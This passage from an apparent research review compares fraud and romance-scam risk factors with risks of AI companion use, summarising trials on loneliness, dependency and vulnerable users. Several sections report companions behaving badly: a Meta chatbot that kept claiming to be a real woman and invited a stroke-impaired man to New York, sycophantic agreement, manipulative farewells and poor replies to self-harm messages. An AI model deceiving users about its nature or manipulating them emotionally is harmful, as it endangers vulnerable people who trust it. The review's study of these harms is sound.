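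Sur and colleagues also estimated that *more* people would report fraud if they had consistently strong social support, perhaps because someone would help them recognise a fraud and admit it. They estimated that consistently low loneliness would slightly reduce susceptibility to scams, as measured by a questionnaire, with a stronger effect among people without a partner. In *Simulating Well-Being and Literacy Interventions to Reduce Elder Scam Susceptibility*, DeLiema and Sur (2022) calculated that raising well-being by 10% would reduce susceptibility over time. This was a simulated increase, so the result holds only if low well-being causes susceptibility.

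Han, Lim and colleagues (2022) tested whether loneliness predicts later financial vulnerability and whether the reverse is true. For *Interpersonal Dysfunction Predicts Subsequent Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Adults*, they questioned 26 people aged 50 or over repeatedly for six months. When participants felt lonelier or less satisfied with their relationships than usual, their financial vulnerability scores tended to be higher two weeks later. Higher vulnerability did not significantly predict later loneliness (p = 0.10), but the sample was too small to rule out an effect. The study also did not measure fraud itself, which could make people lonely even if a slightly higher vulnerability score does not.

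Victims' accounts suggest that fraud can leave people lonely. Balcombe (2025), in *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams*, studied 25 Australians who had fallen for the same fake investment, and was one of the victims himself. Some withdrew from other people out of shame and felt isolated and lonely for up to one or two years. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a systematic review, describes similar withdrawal in other studies and more lasting distress among people defrauded repeatedly. Fear of fraud can also isolate people. It discourages lonely people aged 75 and over from using email and the internet, according to *The unseen price of a scam* by the charity Re-engage.

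Loneliness probably both precedes and follows fraud, but the evidence that it follows is more direct. Victims can describe how shame made them withdraw, whereas no study here shows that loneliness by itself predicted who would later lose money. The two could also reinforce each other, because a victim who has stopped seeing friends may now be on a suckers list with nobody to show the next letter to. Most scam victims in the seized records paid more than once, so some of the loneliness DeLiema and colleagues measured may well have come from earlier scams.

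The timing of the interview could also hide a link between loneliness and fraud. Someone in the middle of a romance scam gets affectionate messages every day and may feel less lonely than they have in years. If a researcher interviews them then, they will count as a victim who isn't lonely. A year later, after losing both the money and the relationship, the same person may have one of the highest loneliness scores in the sample.

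## Which users of AI companions come to harm?

Timing also complicates research on AI companions. A lonely person may feel better while talking to a companion but no better a month later, so the result depends on when researchers ask. But researchers can give companions to some people and not to others and compare the two groups, which they could never do with romance scams.

In trials lasting a few weeks, AI companions have had close to zero effect on loneliness and mental health on average. Heavy users and people with few human relationships tend to be worse off, but it isn't clear that the companion is the reason. Researchers know least about teenagers, people with serious mental illness, and older people with cognitive impairment, the groups whose cases have caused the most alarm.

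### Trials of daily conversation with a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely than at the start and socialised very slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so these changes may have had another cause, such as the holidays or the time of year.

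People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topics but not the time, so this finding doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. People may have talked longer because they were already lonely. The randomly assigned conditions gave less alarming results. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those given a free choice of topic, but also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

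A smaller trial had the comparison group this one lacked. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults either to talk to Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and their place in a community. Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players after one and two weeks, but not at the end. Four weeks later, 22% of the Replika users who replied had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game players were still playing. Replika doesn't seem especially habit-forming for people who try it because a researcher asked them to, though people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

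A trial of 155 people can easily miss small effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, which recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the census, to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions warm and others cold. The warm versions joked, confided in people and claimed to have feelings, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

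People who talked to the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and became keener on future AI companionship. Yet their emotional health was the same as that of people who got the cold versions, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Any average difference between the effects of warm and cold AI was therefore tiny at most, but this comparison is between two groups who both used AI. A month of talking about emotional matters left people slightly worse off emotionally (by 0.06 standard deviations) than a month of talking about politics.

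All of these are small amounts of use. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, whereas a devoted user can spend a whole evening with a companion.

### Relief now, and human company later

Companions seem to relieve loneliness for a while. Julian De Freitas, who also led the study of manipulative farewells, found with colleagues in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The relief continued through a week of daily use but did not increase, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026). The same paper cites a six-week study in which students who used a companion designed for wellness felt better, less lonely and more connected to their university than students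 who did not.

Talking to other people may still relieve loneliness for longer. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Each day they texted another first-year student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas points out that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Either could have biased the comparison in favour of people.

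If AI takes the place of some human contact, people should become less lonely when they stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) by blocking AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, they were still less lonely, though only 442 people were still responding.

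These participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks, so loneliness can apparently rise a little without anyone treating the AI as a friend. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the AI. The trial is weaker evidence about devoted companion users, because everyone in it had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone in love with a chatbot would probably have declined.

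AI companions could also make people less satisfied with the company they already have. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some were assigned to discuss personal problems with an AI that agreed with them, and others with a neutral one. People with the agreeable AI spent as much time with others as those with the neutral AI, but rated their satisfaction with that time at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70. The difference is small, and it fits the explanation that being understood by a machine without effort makes friends seem like harder work.

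### Which participants did worse

Fang and colleagues looked for characteristics that went with worse outcomes after four weeks, allowing for how people had scored at the start.

| Characteristic | Outcome after four weeks | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tendency to become attached to others | Lonelier | 0.11 |
| Tendency to avoid one's own emotions | Lonelier | 0.07 |
| Older age | More dependent on the chatbot | 0.02 |
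| Earlier use of companion chatbots | More dependent on the chatbot | 0.12 |
| Trust in the chatbot | More dependent on the chatbot | 0.13 |
| Chatbot voice of the opposite sex | Lonelier | 0.17 |
| Chatbot voice of the opposite sex | More dependent on the chatbot | 0.16 |
| Being a woman | Socialised less with people | 0.13 |

The coefficients can't be ranked, because a step in age is not comparable to a step in trust. The researchers examined many traits without predicting which would matter, so some of these results may be due to chance. They also measured trust at the end, when dependence on the chatbot could already have increased people's trust in it.

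A more serious problem is that everyone in the trial used a chatbot. People who become strongly attached to others might have grown lonelier that month even without one. To show that a trait makes people vulnerable to a companion, researchers have to show that the companion affects people with the trait more than people without it.

Guingrich and Graziano sorted the 78 people in their study who had used Replika into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism. The more vulnerable group did not report a significantly greater effect of Replika on their social lives than the less vulnerable group did (p = 0.40).

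This is weak reassurance because, with groups of that size, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. They also counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so the two groups would have looked the same if Replika had harmed the vulnerable people and helped everyone else by the same amount.

In the trial, people who said at the start that they wanted someone to talk to right then were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, and people who saw it as humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. General loneliness had almost no connection with seeing it as humanlike (a correlation of 0.03). So a person who is actively looking for company may respond more strongly than one who has been lonely for years and no longer expects any. But the people who saw Replika as humanlike mostly thought it had helped their relationships.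 They may be right, although they may also be less likely than others to notice a problem.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 23% of participants came to like the AI less but feel sadder when conversations with it ended, which the researchers call a sign of dependency. The trial sorted everyone into one of four patterns, so some people would have ended up in this one by chance. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. About one more person in every 23 showed the pattern with a warm version than with a cold one. With a warm version that discussed emotional topics, one more person in every 11 showed it than with a cold version that discussed politics. Signs of dependency therefore reflect how the product behaves as well as who is using it.

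### Why lonely users don't prove that companions cause loneliness

Surveys often find that people who use AI for companionship are lonelier or less happy than people who don't. If lonely people seek out companions, surveys could find this even when the companions help them. Suppose users score 8 out of 10 for loneliness before they take up a companion, and it lowers their score to 6. If non-users average 4, a survey will still find that users are lonelier.

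Something else could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. A divorce may leave someone lonely and with long evenings to fill, and they might then talk to a chatbot that has no effect on their loneliness.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied companion use and well-being. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, with a correlation of −0.47 when companionship was their main reason for using one. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that well-being was lower among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions.

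Having a small social network is a plausible risk factor. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites other research suggesting that heavy, emotionally dependent use crowds out human contact mainly among people who already lack support. But someone with few friends may confide in a chatbot because something has gone badly wrong, so a survey taken at one point in time can't show that confiding made it worse.

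### Following users for a year

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year to try to separate the effect of loneliness on chatbot use from the effect of chatbot use on loneliness. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they report that people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated, based on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt.

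*Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the study as exploratory. It reports that Dunn finds it intuitive that loneliness could lead people to AI, but more surprising that using AI could make people lonelier. The evidence for the second effect is also less consistent. Even repeated surveys can't rule out a common cause, since a break-up in March could increase someone's chatbot use in April and their loneliness by the summer.

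In another year-long study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more a year later. People who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

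Participants whose engagement was one standard deviation higher at the start had well-being only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. This link ran through continued engagement, and there was no significant direct link between initial engagement and later well-being. Compared with the −0.47 from the one-off survey, this suggests most of the gap between companion users and others existed before the year began. But many participants had presumably already been using Character.AI for some time. If it had harmed them before the first survey, their well-being would already have been low then, and adjusting for that would hide the harm.

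The researchers also measured time with other people in the same survey as later well-being, so it is unclear whether seeing friends less made people feel worse or the other way round. Of the original participants, 63% did not return for the second survey. The study will have underestimated the harm if the most troubled users were the most likely to drop out, and overestimated it if the most likely were people who had moved on to a fuller social life.

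### What happens to distressed users over two weeks

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 experienced companion users. For seven days, the participants chatted with role-play characters on a platform the researchers had modelled on Character.AI, and reported their mood three times a day. Then they stopped chatting for a week.

The researchers grouped participants by their levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety at the start of the study. Fifty-seven people formed a healthy group. The other 45, or 44% of the sample, fell into three vulnerable groups: 12 people who were mainly anxious, 10 with mild distress and 23 who scored high on all three measures. Because the groups were based on starting levels, the 44% does not measure how many people got worse.

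Mood tended to rise during each day's conversations. Symptoms of depression fell over the week of use in the mildly distressed group and in the group with high scores on everything. However, people who score unusually badly on a questionnaire tend to score closer to average the next time, and without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

The evidence of harm is weaker still. In the anxious group, mood declined between the first and sixth days (p = 0.024), but this was one of many tests, and the group had 12 people. Deng and colleagues also report that depression rose again in the mildly distressed group after the conversations stopped, which they call a significant rebound (p = 0.040). That p-value must be a mistake, because the test statistic they give, Z = 1.05, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29. A rise of this size could easily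 be due to chance.

An automatic filter flagged 24% of the healthy group's exchanges, mostly for violence or harassment, but only 6% to 11% of exchanges in the vulnerable groups. An interest in violent stories is therefore probably a poor sign of distress. The type of character may matter more. Mentors and supportive friends improved the mood of every group, while the effects of romantic partners and antagonists varied much more. But participants chose their own characters, and those who chose to argue with a bully may already have been in a different mood from those who chose a mentor.

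### When emotional reliance becomes harmful

Emotional reliance can be harmless, as it is for many people who turn to a friend, a pet or a radio programme for comfort. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish it from overreliance, in which the reliance becomes compulsive, shuts other people out or weakens the user's ability to make their own decisions. They also distinguish overreliance from harm, because a person can rely too much on an AI without being harmed.

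The researchers read 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding any that were purely storytelling. They found behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and visible harm in 12 (10.5%). Even if all 12 also contained this behaviour, five in six of the conversations with it contained no visible harm. The behaviour appeared in about one in ten of the users' messages.

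These percentages don't show how common overreliance is among companion users in general. People who donate their chats may have less to hide than people who don't. Half of the chat histories with usable dates covered less than about two and a half hours, which is far too short to show a gradual withdrawal from friends. A transcript also can't show a missed exam or a neglected marriage unless the user mentions it.

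Harm tended to appear when several factors combined, such as distress, deference to the AI's judgement and a lack of other support. If larger studies confirm this, a change in how someone uses a companion may be a better warning sign than their age or diagnosis. For example, a user who starts asking the companion whether to see their sister, and then stops seeing her, would cause more concern than one who has chatted for an hour every night for years and still goes out on Saturdays.

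### Attachment and the loss of a companion

People with attachment anxiety worry that others will leave them and seek constant reassurance, which a companion can supply at any hour. Guingrich and Graziano cite an earlier study in which attachment anxiety was a better predictor than loneliness of how readily people saw human qualities in objects. There is less evidence that attachment anxiety leads to harm. The people who became lonelier in Fang and colleagues' trial had a strong tendency to become attached to others, a broader trait that overlaps with attachment anxiety.

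The effects of attachment are clearest when a companion changes or disappears. De Freitas describes research on Replika users who said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. When the company removed the app's erotic role-play, their posts on Reddit became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health. Users who described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to react this way. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of the closure of another app, Soulmate, in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

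This harm resembles the romance scam victim's loss of a partner, except that the user usually knew the partner was software. Researchers can also attribute it to the product more easily than they can a gradual change in loneliness, because they can compare what users wrote before and after the date of the company's decision. The most attached users may be the worst off when the service ends, even if they were the best off while it lasted.

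### Mental illness and delusions

Deng and colleagues excluded anyone who was seriously mentally ill or in psychiatric treatment, for ethical reasons. The trials of ordinary adults will have included some people with depression or anxiety, but far too few with severe illness to show how companions affect them. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to messages about depression, anxiety and self-harm. A user in crisis may therefore get a bad reply, but the audits don't show how often a reply makes the crisis worse.

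There is also evidence of benefit. In one survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Nobody can check what would have happened without the app, but it would be unfair to dismiss these accounts while taking users' accounts of harm seriously.

The evidence on people prone to delusions is even thinner. It consists mainly of case reports and news stories about users who came to believe, for example, that a chatbot had revealed a secret mission to them. Companions could plausibly strengthen such beliefs, because a friend will often question a strange belief, while a companion designed to please may agree and add details. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people who spent three weeks with an agreeable AI became no more certain of their views than people with a neutral one. The participants were ordinary Americans discussing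 jobs, habits and relationships, so the trial doesn't show what happens when someone is losing touch with reality.

Kirk and colleagues found that a month of talking to a warm AI raised ordinary people's belief that AI is really conscious by about five points on a 100-point scale, compared with talking to a cold version. A single conversation had no such effect. Believing that an AI is conscious is not a delusion in the psychiatric sense, and most participants still thought AI was not conscious. But if warmth can shift the beliefs of healthy adults within a month, researchers have good reason to test its effects carefully with people who already struggle to tell what is real.

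### Young users

The public debate has centred on teenagers, but none of the trials described here recruited schoolchildren. Researchers have mainly measured how much teenagers use companions. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 13% used one every day. A third had chosen to discuss something important with a companion instead of a person. Nguyen and colleagues cite another survey, in which 12% of American teenagers, which would be more than two million people, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The figures probably differ so much because a teenager who once tried a talking cartoon character counts as a user only in the first survey.

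The best-known case is Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a Character.AI persona. His mother alleged in a lawsuit that he had come to see it as a romantic partner and had withdrawn from the rest of his life. The case shows that a dangerous relationship can form and that the people around a child may not see how serious it is. Neither the case nor the company's settlements with families show how much the chatbot contributed to his death.

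De Freitas argues that adolescents may be especially vulnerable because they become sensitive to social approval before they can fully control their impulses. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is about adolescents in general, and nobody has tested it by comparing how teenagers and adults respond to the same companion. The participants in Fang and colleagues' trial were all adults, and the older ones became more dependent on the chatbot.

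### Older users and people with cognitive impairment

Thongbue Wongbandue set out to meet a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie", which Meta had developed from an earlier character made with the model Kendall Jenner. He and the chatbot had exchanged flirtatious messages on Facebook Messenger before it invited him to New York. Wongbandue had never fully recovered from a stroke and had recently got lost while walking in his own neighbourhood.

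Reuters reported in August 2025 that his wife and daughter had tried to talk him out of the trip that March. They didn't know whom he was going to see. The police said they could not stop him from leaving, but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He fell in the dark while hurrying to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

In routine activity theory's terms, Wongbandue had capable guardians. His family noticed that something was wrong and acted, and so did the police. They failed partly because they couldn't see the conversation, as relatives of romance scam victims often can't. The label identifying the character as AI didn't protect him either, because the character kept telling him the opposite.

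One death isn't enough to tell how often this happens or how much the stroke increased the danger. But the trials would miss this kind of harm, because their questionnaires measure loneliness, mood and dependence, and someone happily planning to meet a woman who doesn't exist might score well on all three.

There is little systematic research on older companion users. Guingrich and Graziano's trial and Nguyen and colleagues' study of donated chats both included people in their seventies, but half of the trial's participants were 32 or younger, and the average age of the chat donors was 33. Neither study measured cognitive impairment. Kirk and colleagues' sample matched the British population more closely, so its finding of no average effect on mental health is some evidence about older people too, but the effect on people over 75 could differ from the average for all adults.

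The three available findings about age are about use and dependence. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, the odds of having used AI for companionship or emotional support fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 70-year-old's odds were less than half a 30-year-old's. But among Character.AI users who returned for the second survey in *Living with AI Companions*, older people used chatbots slightly more intensively and more for companionship than younger people who had started at the same level. Older people were also more dependent in Fang and colleagues' trial. Together, these findings suggest that fewer older people take up a companion, but that those who do may become more involved with it. The last two studies were mostly of younger adults, so the pattern may not hold at 80.

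De Freitas suggests that someone who has lost a spouse or a pet may have nobody left to look after, so a companion that seems to need them could fill that gap. Such a person might find it particularly hard to leave when the companion claims to be hurt. They might also get satisfaction from feeling needed, and nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

Older people could also have more to gain than most users. De Freitas told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they are among the loneliest groups, and experiments he ran with colleagues found that companions relieve loneliness, at least for a while. New York State's ageing office gives ElliQ devices to isolated older residents and has reported large reductions in their loneliness. Those reports rely on users' own accounts and have no comparison group, but the same is true of much of the evidence of harm. Trials of robotic pets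 in dementia care had stronger designs, and some found improvements in mood or agitation, but robotic pets, unlike chatbots, can't invite users to travel to meet them.

The main worry about younger users is that a companion will replace time with other people, but this applies less to users who have little such time to lose. A housebound woman of 85 whose only visitor is a carer on weekday mornings loses little human company by talking to a device in the afternoon, and may gain a good deal. But because she is so isolated, if she hears something false or dangerous from the device on a Friday evening, nobody may find out until Monday.

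## Which fraud risk factors carry over to AI companions?

Fraud researchers have spent decades identifying risk factors, such as being so isolated that nobody hears about a problem for days. These factors can't simply be used to fill the gaps in research on AI companions, because a trait can raise the risk of fraud for reasons that don't apply to companions. For example, people without savings may fall for a fake prize because they need the money, but companion apps don't offer prizes.

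No study seems to have measured susceptibility to fraud and attachment to a chatbot in the same people, which would be the most direct approach. Gressel and colleagues came closest. They recorded how trusting their participants were in general and later whether they installed an app at a language model's request, but the participants thought the model was a person. For now, applying the fraud findings to companions requires comparing two separate sets of studies.

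### A test for carrying a risk factor over

A risk factor carries over if three conditions hold: the same psychological mechanism is at work, people with the trait are exposed to companions as well as scams, and the harm is comparable.

The harm a group suffers depends on what share of its members use companions, as well as on the risk to each user. Suppose a memory impairment makes a user five times as likely to come to harm, but people with that impairment are only a tenth as likely to use a companion. The group would suffer half as much harm per person as everyone else, although each user in it would be in much more danger. A regulator counting cases might therefore ignore the impairment, but a daughter setting up an app for her father should take it into account.

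Harm is harder to compare, because fraud studies mostly measure payments and companion users mostly lose things other than money. The most useful fraud evidence here comes from people who fell for a scam but lost no money. In *The Online dating romance scam*, Buchanan and Whitty asked 231 such people to rate how much the experience distressed them from 1 to 7. They averaged 3.55, compared with 5.72 for people who lost money. Lonelier and more neurotic people were more distressed, although neither trait predicted who would fall for a scam.

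So a trait may have no bearing on whether a scammer succeeds and still affect how much it hurts to lose the partner. For companion users, the risk of being hurt by the loss matters more. But the survey took place after the scam, so the distress may have made people lonelier, rather than loneliness making the distress worse.

### Ten factors compared

In the table below, "supported" means there is direct evidence that companions harm people with the trait more than they harm other users, and no factor meets that standard. "Plausible" means the mechanism fits and there is some evidence from companion users. "Untested" means there is too little evidence to judge. "Does not carry over" means the factor clearly fails one of the three conditions.

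| Factor | Fraud evidence | Companion evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Linked to more self-reported fraud, but not to who fell for romance scams or a simulated benefits scam | Lonelier users are slightly more dependent | Plausible |
| Romantic idealisation | The one trait that distinguished victims from other online daters | Some users idealise their companion, but nobody has shown that they come to more harm | Plausible |
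| Impulsivity | Higher among romance scam victims | No known study | Untested |
| Addictive disposition | Higher among romance scam victims | Some users feel unable to quit, but their disposition is unknown | Plausible |
| Cognitive impairment | Modest link, perhaps strongest in mild decline | One well-documented death, and warnings from carers | Plausible |
| Age | Romance scam victims mostly middle-aged; older victims lose more | Users mostly young; older ones possibly more dependent | Does not carry over |
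| Education | Higher among romance scam victims | Very little | Does not carry over |
| Financial fragility | Linked to more fraud among mail-fraud victims | Very little | Does not carry over |
| Past victimisation | Most mail-fraud victims paid more than once | Very little | Untested |
| Lack of guardians | Mixed | Lower well-being among users with few friends who seek support | Plausible |

### Loneliness and attachment anxiety

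*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) describes a survey of 59 Replika users in which about half mentioned curiosity or an interest in technology as a reason for trying the app, while 24% wanted support because they were lonely. Loneliness may still affect who finds it hard to stop using a companion.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 666 adults in China, recruited through online communities of companion users. The survey measured dependence with six statements, including one about trying to cut down without success. Lonelier users were slightly more dependent, with a correlation of 0.19. The link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how human the companion seemed and how well it met needs such as feeling accepted.

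However, this doesn't show that loneliness is harmless. Lonelier users said that the companion met more of their needs (a correlation of 0.34), and users whose needs it met were more dependent on it. If loneliness leads to dependence because a companion meets more of a lonely person's needs, adjusting for met needs will hide the effect.

Having their needs met was also more strongly linked to dependence among lonelier users (a coefficient of 0.41) than among less lonely users (0.23). This difference was not significant among the 583 people who used one of five named companion apps, and it was largest among the 83 who used something else. The data from the five apps are still compatible with the estimate for the whole sample, so the paper's claim that the pattern is absent on those apps is too strong.

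Liu and colleagues found almost the same pattern for attachment anxiety. Neither Whitty's panel study nor the dating-site surveys measured it, so the companion research suggests a factor for fraud researchers to test. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) describes the opposite tendency, attachment avoidance, in which people prefer to keep their distance. These people might have little interest in a companion, or they might welcome one that never asks for much.

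### Idealisation, addiction and impulse

People who idealise romance may overlook oddities in a scammer's story. An AI companion has fewer oddities to notice, because the user helped design it and it really is attentive at any hour. *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?* cites research in which Replika users idealised their companion and experienced its love as unconditional.

The danger for idealists may therefore be that they come to find human partners disappointing. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who said that a relationship with an AI companion had raised their expectations of future partners. They saw this as a benefit because it gave them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well, but they also said they were less interested in romantic relationships with people. These accounts suggest that companions may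 increase idealisation as well as attract idealists, and a single survey could not distinguish between the two.

Participants also described the relationship as a drug they could not quit. But AI companions might be hard for anyone to give up, so this doesn't show that people with an addictive disposition are at greatest risk. Addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use. Some researchers adapt questionnaires about other technology addictions, while others write new ones. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some of the new questionnaires may not distinguish emotional dependence from relying on AI for practical tasks.

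Even strong distress over changes to a companion is ambiguous evidence of addiction. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' distress when Replika removed erotic role-play to withdrawal, but it could equally have been grief. People who grieve for a pet are not usually considered addicted to it, and in research that De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet.

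Impulsivity seems less likely to carry over. It probably matters in fraud because scammers rush their victims, whereas harm from a companion usually builds up over months, which gives even an impulsive person time to reconsider. The exception may be spending inside the app, such as paying for more messages during a quarrel with the companion. Researchers could test this cheaply if a company gave them its payment records.

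### Money, education and earlier scams

Financial fragility doesn't carry over to AI companions because the mechanism that makes it a risk factor for fraud is missing. A lack of money may even reduce exposure, since Smith and colleagues note that some apps charge for longer or more complex conversations. A free companion could still attract people who can't afford therapy or evenings out, but that would be a different mechanism, and the fraud research is not evidence for it.

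The finding that romance scam victims are well educated probably reflects who uses dating sites. Earlier research on fraud in general was contradictory. Buchanan and Whitty cite one study in which the most vulnerable consumers were older, poorer and less educated, and another in which younger and better-educated people were more at risk. If the effect of education depends on the type of fraud, education is unlikely to predict much about who is vulnerable to a product that isn't fraud. The idea that educated people are too confident of spotting a scam doesn't carry over either, because companion users usually aren't being scammed.

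It is harder to judge whether past victimisation carries over. *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (2026) found that earlier exposure to scams was the strongest predictor of vulnerability to deception that uses AI. The study attributes this partly to scammers targeting the same people repeatedly, which does not apply to companion users, who mostly choose the app themselves.

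Past trauma may also make some people easier to exploit. The fraud researcher Marti DeLiema told Think Global Health that many victims had been through trauma before the scam, which left them less able to notice the warning signs. Trauma could plausibly also lead someone to an AI companion and make its reassurance harder to give up.

### What guardians can check

Other people can protect someone from a scam by checking what the scammer says. Older people in Hong Kong relied on relatives to confirm one another's whereabouts, according to *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*. If a caller claims to be a grandson in a police station, a phone call to the grandson will show whether it's true.

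An ordinary companion relationship has no such fact to check. A friend can only notice that the user has changed, which takes longer and is easier to dispute. Apart from acting as guardians, friends also provide company. A user with few friends therefore has fewer people who might notice a change and fewer alternatives to the companion. This makes having few friends a plausible risk factor, though it would work differently than it does in fraud.

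### Middle-aged victims and young users

Most of the romance scam victims in Whitty's panel were between 35 and 54, whereas 81% of the companion users in Liu and colleagues' sample were 35 or younger and only 8% were 46 or over. Recruiting through social media will have exaggerated the difference, but Chen and Hiniker note that romantic companions are most popular among people in early adulthood.

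Companion use extends beyond the young, though. Futurism reports on an American survey of 2,989 people in which nearly one in five had tried a chatbot that simulates romance, compared with a quarter of those aged 18 to 29. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes a study of young American adults in which romantic use was not concentrated in any demographic group.

The ages differ at least partly because exposure differs. Romance scammers look for people who have savings and want a partner, while companion apps have spread among people already comfortable with AI. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 47 of 56 younger participants had used a language model, compared with 9 of 74 older ones. The two groups' trust in AI did not differ significantly. If this is true more widely, many older people are avoiding harm from companions because they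 haven't tried one, not because they would be wary.

A screening rule based on the typical romance scam victim would therefore flag educated people of about 45 and miss most companion users. The psychological profile is more likely to carry over, because a 22-year-old can idealise a partner as readily as a 50-year-old. But nobody has yet tested this by giving companion users the questionnaires that fraud researchers use. Age patterns may also change quickly. Today's young users will keep their habits into middle age, and general assistants may bring companionship to older people who would never have downloaded a companion app.

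### When the user cannot keep in mind that the partner is software

Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, who, like a scam victim, acted on a false belief about who he was talking to. If he had understood and remembered that no woman was waiting in New York, he would have had no reason to run for the train.

Cognitive impairment is the fraud risk factor whose mechanism best fits AI companions. In *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care*, a hospice nurse warned that people with dementia may easily confuse AI output with reality. A professional carer interviewed for *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* thought one client would know the robot Pepper was not a person, but that someone with advanced dementia might not. These are informed opinions, not measurements, and nobody knows how many people with dementia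 use AI companions.

Milder cognitive problems may also matter. *Practical judgment in aging* studied people with subjective cognitive decline, who feel that their memory or thinking is getting worse. People who knew them rated them as more socially vulnerable than older people without such complaints, though the difference in susceptibility to scams was not significant. People with subjective cognitive decline may be independent enough to make complicated decisions alone while their judgement is declining. They could set up a companion without help, and their family might not think to ask about it.

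Asking users whether the companion is real may not reveal the problem, because someone with a failing memory might say "it's a computer" in a clinic and still pack a suitcase that evening to go and meet it.

Some people object to the deception itself, whether or not it leads to an accident. *AI Robots are Coming for your Children* (2026) argues that informed consent is meaningless if someone cannot understand that they are talking to an AI. It cites a study in which 69% of older adults were uncomfortable with the idea of others letting them believe an artificial companion was human. That is a good reason not to deceive them, but the practical danger depends on what the false belief leads a person to do. For example, someone who believes a robot seal is alive can still stroke it safely.

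### When the user knows and stays

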